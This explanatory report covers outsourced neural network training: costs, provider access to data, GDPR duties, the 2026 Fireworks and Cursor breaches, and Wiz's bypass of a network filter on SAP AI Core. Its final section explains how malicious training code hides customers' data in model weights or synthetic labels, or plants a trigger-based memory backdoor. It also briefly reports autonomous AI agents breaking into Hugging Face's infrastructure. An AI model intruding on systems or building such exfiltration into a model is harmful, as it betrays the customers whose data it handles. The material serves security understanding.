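# Outsourced neural network training: third-party access to data and models, and backdoors inserted by the provider

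## What outsourced training is and why developers buy it

Outsourced training means training a neural network, wholly or partly, on machines or by people that the developer does not control. The customer is the person or organisation that pays for the model. The provider is the commercial service that trains it or runs the machines used for training. The practice is ordinary, and Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, call the cloud the dominant platform for adapting and running large models. Outsourcing saves the customer money and labour, but it gives the provider access to the training data and, temporarily or permanently, to the model.

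### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and its output is another list, such as a probability for each kind of road sign. In between, the numbers pass through layers of small units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by constants, adds the results and one further constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function φ to the total:

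output = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The w's are weights and b is a bias, though people usually say "weights" for both. The architecture consists of the number of layers, their sizes and φ, which an engineer chooses in advance. Two networks with the same architecture can do entirely different jobs because their weights differ.

Training is the search for good weights. It needs examples with known right answers (photographs x, each with a label z) and a loss function L, which measures how far the network's answer falls from the label. Write Θ for all the weights together and F(x; Θ) for the network's output. Training then looks for the Θ that makes this sum, taken over every example, as small as possible:

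L(F(x₁; Θ), z₁) + L(F(x₂; Θ), z₂) + …

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the first work to describe the risk of a dishonest provider in detail, points out that finding the best Θ is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general. Engineers instead use heuristics that adjust the weights slightly, many times over, and this repetition makes training expensive.

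A network can do well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so developers hold back some labelled examples, called the validation set, and measure the finished network's accuracy on them. In the arrangement that Gu and colleagues model, the customer judges the delivered network only by its accuracy on the validation set, and accepts it if that accuracy reaches an agreed level.

Transfer learning reduces the computation needed by starting from a network already trained for another task. This works because much of what a network computes is reusable. For example, the early layers of an image classifier detect edges and simple shapes, which are useful for classifying almost any picture. The developer either adjusts all the weights slightly or replaces the last few layers and retrains only those. This can turn a classifier of book reviews into a classifier of DVD reviews. According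 to Gu and colleagues, transfer learning takes a few hours on one GPU (a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most neural-network arithmetic), while training from scratch takes weeks on many processors.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, usually private, dataset. One method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), needs less compute because it trains only a small portion of the parameters and leaves the rest unchanged.

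### Who does what

The expanded 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, divides outsourcing into full outsourcing to a cloud provider and transfer learning from a downloaded model. These two categories are too broad to describe the current market.

Renting machines is the form of outsourcing closest to training in-house. The provider supplies computers by the hour, and the customer copies its data to them, runs its own code and downloads the weights at the end.

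In a managed training job, the customer uploads the data and a script or model description, and the provider's software starts the machines, runs the job and saves the weights for the customer to collect. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, is an unusual version of this. The customer writes the training loop and calls a few basic operations that run on the company's clusters, such as computing the gradients (the direction in which each weight should move) or updating the weights. According to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, a profile for investors, customers can download the saved weights.

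In a closed fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and can then send inputs to the tuned model, but never receives its weights, which stay on the provider's machines. OpenAI's service worked this way, and Jin and colleagues report that customers tuned hundreds of thousands of models on it.

A contractor builds the whole model and chooses the methods. OpenAI announced a scheme of this kind at its developer conference in November 2023. A dedicated group of its researchers would work with a client to train a model for one specialised domain. OpenAI met dozens of clients in the months that followed.

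*BadNets* treats reusing a pre-trained model as partial outsourcing. That seems right, because someone else did most of the training without the customer observing it, even though the customer often pays nothing and does the last stage of training on its own machines.

| Form | Who holds the data | Who runs the code | Who keeps the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | Customer, on the provider's hardware | Customer | Customer |
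| Managed training job | Customer, with a copy at the provider | Provider, often from the customer's script | Customer, who collects them from the provider |
| Closed fine-tuning service | Customer, with a copy at the provider | Provider | Provider only |
| Contractor | Customer and contractor | Contractor | Whoever the contract names |
| Reused pre-trained model | Original trainer holds the original data; customer holds its own | Original trainer first, then customer | Original trainer keeps the base model; customer keeps the tuned copy |

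A customer can also combine these forms. For example, someone who tunes Alibaba's Qwen model through Tinker relies on Alibaba for the base model and Thinking Machines for the tuning.

### Why developers pay for it

The obvious reason to outsource training is hardware. Training needs more of it than running a finished model, because the machine has to hold the weights, the gradients, the intermediate results of every layer and the optimiser's running statistics for each weight. A large language model needs several GPUs even to answer questions. Jin and colleagues observe that as models grow, companies increasingly move even open-source ones to the cloud instead of maintaining their own machines.

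Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model once, and the run will occupy a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs for 48 hours, or 384 GPU-hours. The H100 is an older chip that is still commonly rented. Its market rent was $2.95 per GPU-hour at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, charges more. In August 2026, its reserved rate for the whole server was $41.528 an hour in most US regions, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, and the cloud vendor Lyceum found a rate of $55.04 an hour without a reservation. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that collates third-party price guides, estimated in August 2026 that buying such a server would cost $250,000 to $320,000.

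| Eight H100s for one 48-hour run | Rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Market rent, November 2026 | $2.95 per GPU-hour | $1,133 |
| AWS, reserved, August 2026 | $41.528 per server-hour | $1,993 |
| AWS, on demand, August 2026 | $55.04 per server-hour | $2,642 |
| Purchase, August 2026 | one payment | $250,000 to $320,000 |

For a single run, buying a server costs at least 220 times the market rent. The owner keeps the server afterwards, though, so a fairer comparison is how long it must be in use before the rent saved equals the purchase price. At the market rent of $2.95, that takes between 10,600 and 13,600 hours, or roughly 15 to 19 months of continuous use. At Amazon's reserved rate, it takes eight to eleven months. These figures leave out electricity, cooling and staff, which would lengthen the break-even time, and resale value, which would shorten it. Buying may well be cheaper for a laboratory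 that trains every day of the year. A company with one such run a month would need between 18 and 24 years to break even at the market rent, which is longer than the server would last.

GPU rents changed considerably during 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes high prices and almost nothing to rent early in the year. Amazon raised its reserved rates by about 20% on 1 July, the second rise of the year, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). Reports from November conflict. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, while EconoTimes reported that H100 rents were rising slowly. These changes don't affect the decision for a single training run, because the company would still rent if rents doubled or halved.

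Developers also outsource because their demand is uneven, as in the example above. Most customers train in bursts, and a machine costs its owner the same whether it is idle or working. A provider can fill the gaps with other customers' jobs. Tinker runs several customers' jobs on the same hardware at once, which LoRA makes possible because each job changes so few parameters. The company expects this sharing to lower costs, according to The Decoder. But bursts tend to coincide, and customers who want machines in the same week bid against each other. HKU SPACE's *Secure short-term GPU capacity for ML workloads with EC2 Capacity Blocks*, a guide to Amazon's offerings, advises anyone with a large job to start planning at least three weeks ahead.

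Expertise is scarce too. A managed service divides a job among many GPUs, restarts it when a machine fails and schedules the next one for the customer. The typical buyer knows its own field better than it knows machine learning. Sacra gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that wants a model tuned on its own research data and safety protocols. Such a company may have few machine-learning staff, which gives it a strong reason to outsource, but it also has a lot to lose because its data is valuable.

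The last reason is that some base models can be tuned only on machines that their owner controls or has approved. The owners of GPT and Gemini keep the weights confidential, so even a customer with plenty of its own GPUs has to send its data to the provider to get a tuned version. Jin and colleagues stress that the tuned model can also run only where the provider runs it.

### The market in 2017 and now

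When Gu and colleagues wrote *BadNets* in 2017, the big cloud companies already sold training as a service. Google's Cloud Machine Learning Engine accepted training data and a model written in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and trained the model in the cloud. Microsoft had Azure Batch AI Training. Amazon offered a ready-made virtual machine with several machine-learning frameworks installed, which customers ran on computers rented from Amazon. As evidence of demand, *BadNets* reports that bidding for an Amazon machine with 16 GPUs reached $144 an hour, the maximum possible, two days before the submission deadline for NIPS, then the largest machine-learning conference. That is $9 per GPU-hour, about three times the late-2026 rent of an H100, for much slower chips. The spike shows that demand can rise sharply before a deadline, but it is weak evidence that outsourcing was popular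 in general, and the paper claims popularity only "at least among researchers".

In late 2026, developers can still easily rent machines from Amazon and many smaller firms. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) drew on advertised H100 rates from 34 providers. Amazon also sells capacity for managed training through its SageMaker service. Tinker began as a closed test in October 2025 and opened to everyone that December, as SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) reported. It charges by the amount of text processed and tunes open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download), including Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

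Developers have fewer ways to fine-tune closed models than they used to. OpenAI is shutting its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages (OpenAI, *Deprecations*). On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there. On 2 July it cut off those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Some OpenAI models can still be tuned through Microsoft. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), on Microsoft's Foundry blog, extended training on those two models for current customers only. The software company Tessl, writing after OpenAI's May announcement, lists two other services as open to enterprise customers, Google's tuning of Gemini on Vertex AI and the tuning of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock.

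Cheaper ready-made models may explain part of the retreat, although OpenAI did not give this reason in its notice. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of using a model fell steeply in 2026 while GPU rents rose. An economist told Phillips that businesses now get a lot of work out of fairly cheap models. Customers who find those models sufficient have less need to train their own.

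Customers who tuned a model at OpenAI can keep using it after January, but only until the company retires the base model it was built on. The shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 was 23 October 2026. Customers who had paid for those models had no copy of the weights to move elsewhere.

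## Who gains access to the data and the model

Other parties may be able to see or alter a model that a customer has paid for. OpenAI, for example, held its fine-tuning customers' training examples and their tuned weights. To know its exposure, a customer has to find out who can read, copy or change each file involved in training.

### Reading, copying and changing

Reading means seeing what a file contains, by eye or with a program. Copying means taking a version that stays usable after the original is gone. Changing means altering or replacing a file so that the customer's training run or finished product uses the new version.

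Anyone who can read a digital file can usually copy it, and a copy can extend their access. If a provider cancels people's passwords, they can no longer read the original, but they keep any copies they made. Permission to change files is more clearly separate. Amazon's S3 storage service, for example, has one permission for downloading a file and another for uploading or overwriting one, and a customer can grant either without the other.

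Customers are more likely to notice that their data has been changed than that it has been copied. Before uploading a dataset, a customer can compute its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the data does. If a later download has the same hash, the stored file hasn't been altered, though the provider may still have trained on something else. Copying leaves the file unchanged, so no test of the file can reveal it. With weights, even changes are hard to detect because the customer has no correct version to compare with the delivered one, and a provider that inserts a backdoor exploits this.

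| | Reading it lets someone | Copying it lets someone | Changing it lets someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Learn its contents, including personal details and stray passwords | Train a rival model or sell the records | Poison what the model learns |
| Training code | Learn the method, and any keys stored with it | Reuse the method | Run different training from what the customer ordered |
| Half-trained checkpoints | Judge how the run is going | Finish the training elsewhere | Steer the rest of the run |
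| Finished weights | Study the model from the inside (white-box access) | Run the model without paying for its training | Substitute a different model |

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through a run so that the job can resume after a machine fails. Checkpoints deserve as much protection as the finished model, because one saved late in the run may work almost as well. They can also be small enough to copy in seconds. A model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, but LoRA might train only 40 million numbers for the same model, which take up 80 megabytes. If the base model is open-weight, an intruder who copies those numbers can legally download the rest.

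Someone who copies the trained model may also get part of the dataset, because networks memorise some of the data they train on.

### Who can hold each kind of access

The provider has the widest access. In a managed training job or a closed fine-tuning service, its software loads the dataset, runs the code and writes every checkpoint, so the provider can read, copy and change all of them. The customer of a closed service can only send inputs to its own model and see the outputs, which is called black-box access.

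When a customer only rents machines, it runs its own code, and the provider has no reason to open the files. But the provider still controls the hardware and the software that divides it among customers. Encrypting the disks helps only partly, because an ordinary processor has to work on decrypted data, and someone with enough control over the machine can read its memory. Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas inside some processors, are meant to prevent this.

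If a customer downloads a model and fine-tunes it on its own machines, the original trainer never sees the customer's data. But the trainer could have changed the base weights in any way before publishing them.

Particular people at a provider have access, such as engineers who repair failed jobs and reviewers who look for misuse. Microsoft's terms for its Azure cloud let authorised employees read prompts and outputs that its abuse filters have flagged. Insiders sometimes tamper with training as well. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research project's training runs. ByteDance was training its own models, but a provider's engineers can have similar access to customers' runs.

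A company that sells fine-tuning may rent its machines from a larger cloud firm and pay other companies to store logs or handle support tickets. The customer may never have heard of these suppliers, but each may be able to access some of the customer's files.

Courts and governments can compel a provider to give them access. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data in its possession, custody or control when it receives a valid order, even if the data is stored in another country. A court hearing a civil lawsuit can also suspend a deletion schedule on which customers rely. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT users and many business customers who sent data through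 OpenAI's API (the interface through which other companies' programs use its models). It applied to the outputs of running models, not to training files, and OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September.

Intruders who steal credentials get whatever access those credentials carry, which may be much less than the provider has. In July 2026 a system of autonomous AI agents broke into part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the open-weight models that developers download. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Tampering was the main risk to developers who had downloaded a model from the site, but read access alone could harm anyone whose records were in the internal datasets.

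### Flaws between customers on shared platforms

Other customers are supposed to have no access. Where customers share machines, the provider depends on software to keep their jobs apart. This is difficult on an AI platform because the service is to run programs written by strangers. Researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz tested several such platforms in 2024 by signing up as ordinary customers.

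One of them was SAP AI Core, where businesses train and run models connected to their SAP software. The Wiz researchers submitted a training job, as any customer can. A filter blocked the job's network traffic from reaching internal systems but exempted traffic from the filter's own user account, so the researchers ran their job under that account's number to get past it. On the internal network they found shared file storage that required no password and contained other customers' code and training datasets. They also found an administrative service that required no password and let them take full control of the cluster, the group of machines that ran the jobs. They could then have read, copied or changed other customers' models and data.

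Wiz reported the problem to SAP on 25 January 2024. SAP issued a fix in February, but Wiz's researchers bypassed it within two weeks using two new flaws. SAP had fixed all the flaws by 15 May, and Wiz published its account in July. According to Wiz, nobody's data was compromised.

The other flaw was at Replicate, a service that runs models its users upload. Wiz uploaded a program for exploring the machine, disguised as a model. Through it, Wiz found an open connection to a queue that held several customers' requests and inserted its own commands into that connection. An attacker could have read what other customers sent to their private models and altered the answers they got back. Wiz told Replicate in January 2024, and Replicate fixed the flaw before Wiz published its findings in May.

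SAP's flaw exposed training datasets directly, while Replicate's affected models in use. Both companies fixed the flaws before any known harm. But Wiz found them because it was looking for them, and an earlier intruder who only copied files might have gone unnoticed, so the absence of known victims is limited evidence that there were none.

### What the provider promises

Contracts are the usual limit on what the provider itself does with a customer's files. The large fine-tuning services make similar promises about how they use these files, but their promises about retention are rather different.

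OpenAI has said since March 2023 that it does not train its own models on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. Its documentation in 2025 said it kept logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days, and kept fine-tuning files until the customer deleted them. Approved customers could get "zero data retention" for many uses of the API, which meant OpenAI did not keep their prompts and answers. Fine-tuning was not eligible, and it requires the service to store the training file for at least the length of the job.

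In 2025, Microsoft's terms for tuning OpenAI's models on Azure reserved each tuned model for the customer that made it. Microsoft promised not to give the training data to OpenAI or other customers, and to use it to improve base models only with permission. The customer could delete the data and the tuned model at any time.

Amazon promised more about retention. According to its documentation for Bedrock, the service that offers tuning of Claude, Bedrock stored no training or validation data after a tuning job finished. Amazon also said that model providers have no access to the accounts in which their models run. Bedrock customers who tune Claude therefore have Amazon's promise that Anthropic will not see their examples.

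These promises have some legal force. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, warned companies selling access to models that breaking their privacy commitments could be unlawful. It added that it had already made businesses delete models built on unlawfully obtained data. A provider that secretly trained on customers' files would risk having to delete the resulting model, as well as damaging its reputation.

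### Duties under the GDPR

If the training data includes personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds duties that the parties can't contract out of. It distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf. In outsourced training, the customer is normally the controller and the provider is the processor. Article 28 requires a binding contract between them and prescribes much of its content.

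The provider may process the data only on the customer's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. It must bind its staff to confidentiality and take appropriate security measures. When the service ends, it must delete or return the data, as the customer chooses, and delete existing copies unless the law requires it to keep them. It must also give the customer the information needed to show that it has complied, and must allow audits.

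Article 28 also covers the provider's suppliers. The provider needs the customer's written authorisation before it brings in another processor. If the authorisation is general, the provider must announce changes so that the customer can object. Each supplier must accept the same data-protection obligations, and the provider remains fully liable to the customer if a supplier fails to meet them. A provider that starts using the data for its own purposes, such as improving its own models, counts as a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. Under Article 83, fines for breaking these rules can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

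Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a processor that learns of a personal data breach must tell the controller "without undue delay". The controller then generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

The GDPR covers only personal data, though, and much valuable training data is not about people. Article 28 does not protect a chip maker's simulation results or a drug company's molecular measurements, so their owners have only contracts and trade-secret law to rely on. Whether the GDPR covers trained weights depends on the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case individually. If a model contains personal data, whoever stores its weights may have duties towards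 the people in the training set.

### What such terms cannot prevent

A contract can penalize misuse, but it can't guarantee that misuse won't happen or that the customer will find out about it. If a provider's employee copies a dataset, the customer's files look the same, and an audit may show only that the provider has a rule against copying. Audits reveal some weaknesses, such as passwords that too many people share, but they are poor at establishing that nobody copied the data.

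A contract does not bind intruders, so the provider can keep every promise about its own use of the data and still have the data stolen. The customer may then have a claim for compensation, usually up to a limit set in the contract, but compensation does not recover the stolen copies.

The risk also depends on what the customer puts in the files. If a dataset contains working passwords, anyone who finds them can use them, even if the provider has promised not to train on the data.

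### The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

Fireworks AI, a Californian company founded in 2022, runs open-weight models for other businesses and also offers training. It had more than 10,000 customers in late 2026, as Greig reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Intruders broke into its systems twice in October, by different routes.

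On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without authorisation. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, traced the events through the notices of the companies involved. In a limited number of customer accounts, the intruder had reached the environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) of evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. These variables included keys and tokens that customers had stored with Fireworks as secrets so that their jobs could log in to other services.

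Fireworks said in its first bulletin, published on 9 October, that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the inputs and outputs of models in use). A customer reading this could reasonably have decided to replace its keys and leave its datasets where they were.

Fireworks hired Unit 42, the investigation team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, and published an update on 9 November. The intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The October bulletin may well have accurately stated what Fireworks knew three days into its investigation. But "no evidence of access" meant only that nobody had found any yet,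 and customers waited another month for the fuller answer.

"Incomplete models" could mean checkpoints from unfinished training runs, or fragments of finished models that the intruder had not managed to copy whole. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, took it to mean unfinished weights. The report also described the exposed data as fragments of datasets, which would make the loss somewhat smaller than the word "datasets" suggests. The two readings of "incomplete models" differ greatly in their consequences for a customer, because a late checkpoint may be nearly as useful as the finished model, while half of a weights file may be useless.

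The other intrusion came through one of Fireworks' suppliers, an outside cloud provider that hosted its research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October. The next day an intruder used it "to reach Fireworks development machines", in the company's words as quoted by Greig, and ran an unauthorised workload there. This exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the files numbered in the tens of thousands and that some contained customer data. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day, by 杨's account, and has seen no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

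The supplier route is worrying because customers could have done little about it. They had chosen Fireworks, and some had presumably checked its security, but they had no dealings with the company that hosted its development machines. It is also unclear why customer data was on those machines. Data often ends up on development machines when engineers need realistic examples for testing, but Fireworks has not given this as the reason.

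Fireworks blamed the early October breach on a financially motivated group engaged in "LLMjacking", which means stealing access to large language models and reselling it while the victim pays for the computing. Google's security researchers, who described the practice on 2 November, had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. If Fireworks is right about the motive, the intruders were after computing and login tokens, not the customers' datasets, but they could still sell any datasets they took. By mid-November, Fireworks had not explained how the intruders first obtained its internal credentials.

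### From a storage key to a malicious extension

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and used Fireworks for both training and inference, was affected most. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, gives an unusually complete account.

Cursor had set up a storage bucket (an online folder for large files) to share data with Fireworks, and had given Fireworks a key to it. The bucket was read-only, so anyone with the key could download files but not change them. It contained coding agent traces, which are records of what Cursor's AI did while helping someone program. Most of the traces were from 2025, and all came from sessions in which the user had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor had permission to train models on them.

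An attacker obtained the key, which Cursor says Fireworks had exposed, and copied data from the bucket. A programmer's session can easily contain passwords, since programs need them to connect to databases and other services. Cursor had tried to remove credentials, but a small number of traces still contained them. The exposed traces belonged to fewer than 0.05% of the users who had Privacy Mode off, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed.

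Some of the leftover credentials gave the attacker access to online tools that Cursor's staff used. There the attacker found archived source code, customer-support data and email conversations, contact details, and summaries of some users' conversations with the coding agent. The attacker also got credentials that some users had sent to Cursor's support team.

The attacker also took a more dangerous credential from Cursor's internal systems, one that allowed its holder to write to the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace. Extensions are add-on programs for the editor, and the cache stores ready-to-download copies of them. On 29 October the attacker put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache, where they remained available for about 11 hours. Anthropic had not published them, and they never appeared in Open VSX, the public registry from which Cursor's marketplace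 takes its extensions. Cursor says at most 5,000 users could have received a malicious copy, and it warned those who had installed one that uninstalling it might not be enough.

The attacker had turned permission to read one company's training data into the ability to run programs on other people's computers. The storage key was read-only, but the files it opened contained other keys, one of which eventually led to a key that allowed changes. A customer that checks only the permissions it has granted a provider will miss this risk, because the provider's access also depends on what the data contains.

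The attacker never reached the separate system that Cursor uses to ship its editor, and the keys that sign official releases stayed safe. Customers' own code repositories were not affected. Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on 1 November, when it blocked an attempt.

Cursor moved its inference away from Fireworks and cut off the company's access to every shared dataset. It also began scanning more of its internal data for stray credentials and, where it could, restricted its suppliers' keys to work only from the expected network. Either measure might have stopped the attack early, because a network restriction would have made the stolen key useless from the attacker's own machines, and better scanning would have left no working passwords in the traces. David advises all customers of AI vendors to take similar steps and to rehearse cutting a vendor off quickly.

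### Exposure from training and exposure from running models

Some customers used Fireworks for things other than training, so not every loss at the company can be attributed to outsourced training.

Uber lost the most sensitive records. On 7 October someone used credentials stolen from Fireworks to access images of driver's licences in Uber's cloud storage, along with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. The breach affected 149,346 people, according to Lilly's *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (2026). Uber had created the storage for Fireworks's work, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). The stolen credentials were valid there, so Uber's security systems raised no alarm, but the credentials gave no access to any other Uber system. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut its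 data connections to the company. By 13 October Uber had established that the intruder had reached personal information, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). Uber said in its notice of 10 November that it had found no misuse.

Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) quotes an Uber spokesperson as saying that Fireworks "had access to some Uber data". The statement doesn't specify what Fireworks was doing with the data. Uber might have wanted a model trained to read licences, or it might have been using an existing model to check them. The incident is good evidence that an AI provider's credentials can expose a customer's data, but it doesn't establish that training data leaked.

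Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to classify conversations for Insights, a feature that tells customers how they use AI (*Fireworks AI incident*, 2026). The stolen data included transcripts of chats with Notion AI that Notion had used for Insights. Fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected, and in most of those cases the transcripts had no label linking them to a person or workspace. People do paste passwords into chats, however, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any they had shared. This exposure came from running models and would have happened even if Notion had never trained one.

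Deleting data after a theft also achieves little, as Notion's timeline shows. Fireworks first contacted Notion on the evening of 2 November about a small dataset that turned out to contain only synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it had at Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed which data they had taken. Notion had deleted its data before it knew of any loss of customer data, but the intruders already had a copy.

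Training tends to expose data for longer than inference does. A training run usually goes through the dataset more than once, so a managed service keeps the file for at least the length of the job, while inference requires each input only until the model has answered it. But a company that wants a million old chats classified may upload them as a file and collect the results later, and that file is as exposed as a training set while it is stored. This may be how Notion's transcripts became accessible even though Fireworks found no impact on its live inference service, but neither company has said so.

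Fireworks' response followed the same division between stored data and data that only passes through. According to 杨, it temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves, for both managed training and batch inference. It left open its Training SDK, a set of software tools for training that retains no customer data by default. Fireworks reported that neither intrusion affected the SDK.

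## Models made to carry their training data out

A supplier can obtain a customer's training data without access to the files if the finished model contains a copy of the data. The supplier might be the author of the training code or the publisher of a base model. The customer trains on its own machines, perhaps with no internet connection, and then publishes the model or puts it online. Anyone who knows how the data was stored can then extract it.

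This differs from ordinary memorisation, which is unplanned. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) described how networks memorise rare details of their training data that are irrelevant to the task, even while their performance on new examples is still improving. It called this "unintended memorization" and measured it by planting made-up secrets in the data. Unintended memorisation leaks data haphazardly, but a supplier that deliberately encodes data can recover much more, because it chooses what the model stores and knows how to read it back.

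### Code that writes data into the weights

Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov worked out how a model could be made to carry its training data out in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017), published the same year as *BadNets*. In their scenario, the supplier provides only the training code. The customer runs it in an isolated environment, checks the model's accuracy on held-back examples and releases the model. The supplier then gets either the model's weights or the ability to send it inputs and see its answers.

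The simplest encoding uses the low-order bits of the weights. A computer typically stores a weight as 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the rough size and 23 for the finer digits. The malicious code trains the model normally, compresses and encrypts some of the training data, and writes the result over the last few bits of every weight. A model with N weights and b overwritten bits in each can hold N × b / 8 bytes of hidden data.

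One of Song and colleagues' networks had 460,000 weights and sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. The researchers could overwrite 18 bits of each weight, which gave them 460,000 × 18 / 8 = 1,035,000 bytes, enough for about 1,010 uncompressed greyscale photographs at 1,024 bytes each. Overwriting those bits changes a weight by at most about 3%, and accuracy fell only from 92.89% to 92.75%. A text classifier with 2.6 million weights (a simple linear model, not a neural network) had room for 7.15 megabytes, which held 70% of its training documents after compression, and its accuracy did not fall.

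A fine-tuned language model could hold more. A LoRA file with 40 million numbers can store 10 megabytes at two bits per number, or roughly ten million characters of plain text. This is only a calculation. Song and colleagues used 32-bit weights, and the 16-bit formats common today have fewer spare bits.

Malicious code can also store data during training, by adding a term to the loss:

C = −λ · |corr(Θ, s)|

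Here, s is a list of secret values, such as the pixel brightnesses of some training images, with one value for each weight. Corr is the correlation coefficient, and λ sets how much the term counts. As training reduces the loss, the weights become roughly a rescaled copy of the pixels, and the supplier scales them back to the range 0 to 255 to see the pictures. In the code, the added term looks much like a regulariser, a common term that discourages overly complex models.

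A similar term can store data in the signs of the weights, with positive standing for 1 and negative for 0, by penalizing each weight whose sign is wrong. This stores only one bit per weight, so a pixel needs eight weights, but the recovered images can be much sharper.

All three encodings require access to the weights. For a supplier that can only query the model, Song and colleagues hid the data in the labels of synthetic examples. The malicious code generates meaningless images, most of them blank except for a pixel or so, and adds them to the training set with labels that encode the secret. The network learns these labels alongside its real task. The supplier later regenerates the same images, sends them to the model and reads the secret from the predicted labels. A classifier with two categories gives one bit per image. Song and colleagues reduced each pixel to 16 shades, or four bits,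 so they could store a face of 50 by 50 pixels in 10,000 synthetic images.

The table compares the encodings on one network, which classified photographs of faces by gender with 97.44% accuracy when trained without hidden data. The figure of 460 faces is the number of uncompressed images that would fit in the network's capacity of 9.2 million bits.

| Encoding | Access needed | Faces stored | Average error per pixel, out of 255 | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
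|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits | Weights | About 460 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Correlation | Weights | 200 | 15.0 | −0.16 |
| Signs | Weights | 25 | 0.15 | +0.01 |
| Labels of synthetic images | Answers only | 17 | 11.4 | −0.50 |

Accuracy fell more on harder tasks. When the network had to identify which of 530 people was in a picture, the sign encoding lowered accuracy by up to 2.63 percentage points and the synthetic labels by up to 3.72. A customer might notice a drop that large by comparing the model with an honestly trained one, but customers usually don't have one.

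### Encodings that survive compression

Customers often quantise a model before using it, storing each weight in fewer bits, or prune it by setting the least important weights to zero. Either step can accidentally erase data hidden in the weights' low-order bits.

Researchers have since found more robust methods. *Transpose Attack* (2023) described training one set of weights to do its normal job when run forwards and to reproduce training images when run backwards. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) described tampered training code that makes a model return stored images in response to a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need access to the weights.

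Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, hid the attack in a training tool that looks like a convenient open-source package. The tool writes images into some of the classifier's weights before training and freezes those weights. The rest of the network learns to compensate for them. Kim and colleagues stored 100 images of 64 by 64 pixels and recovered them almost perfectly. Quantising the model to 8 bits destroyed data hidden in low-order bits, but the images stored by this tool remained recognisable.

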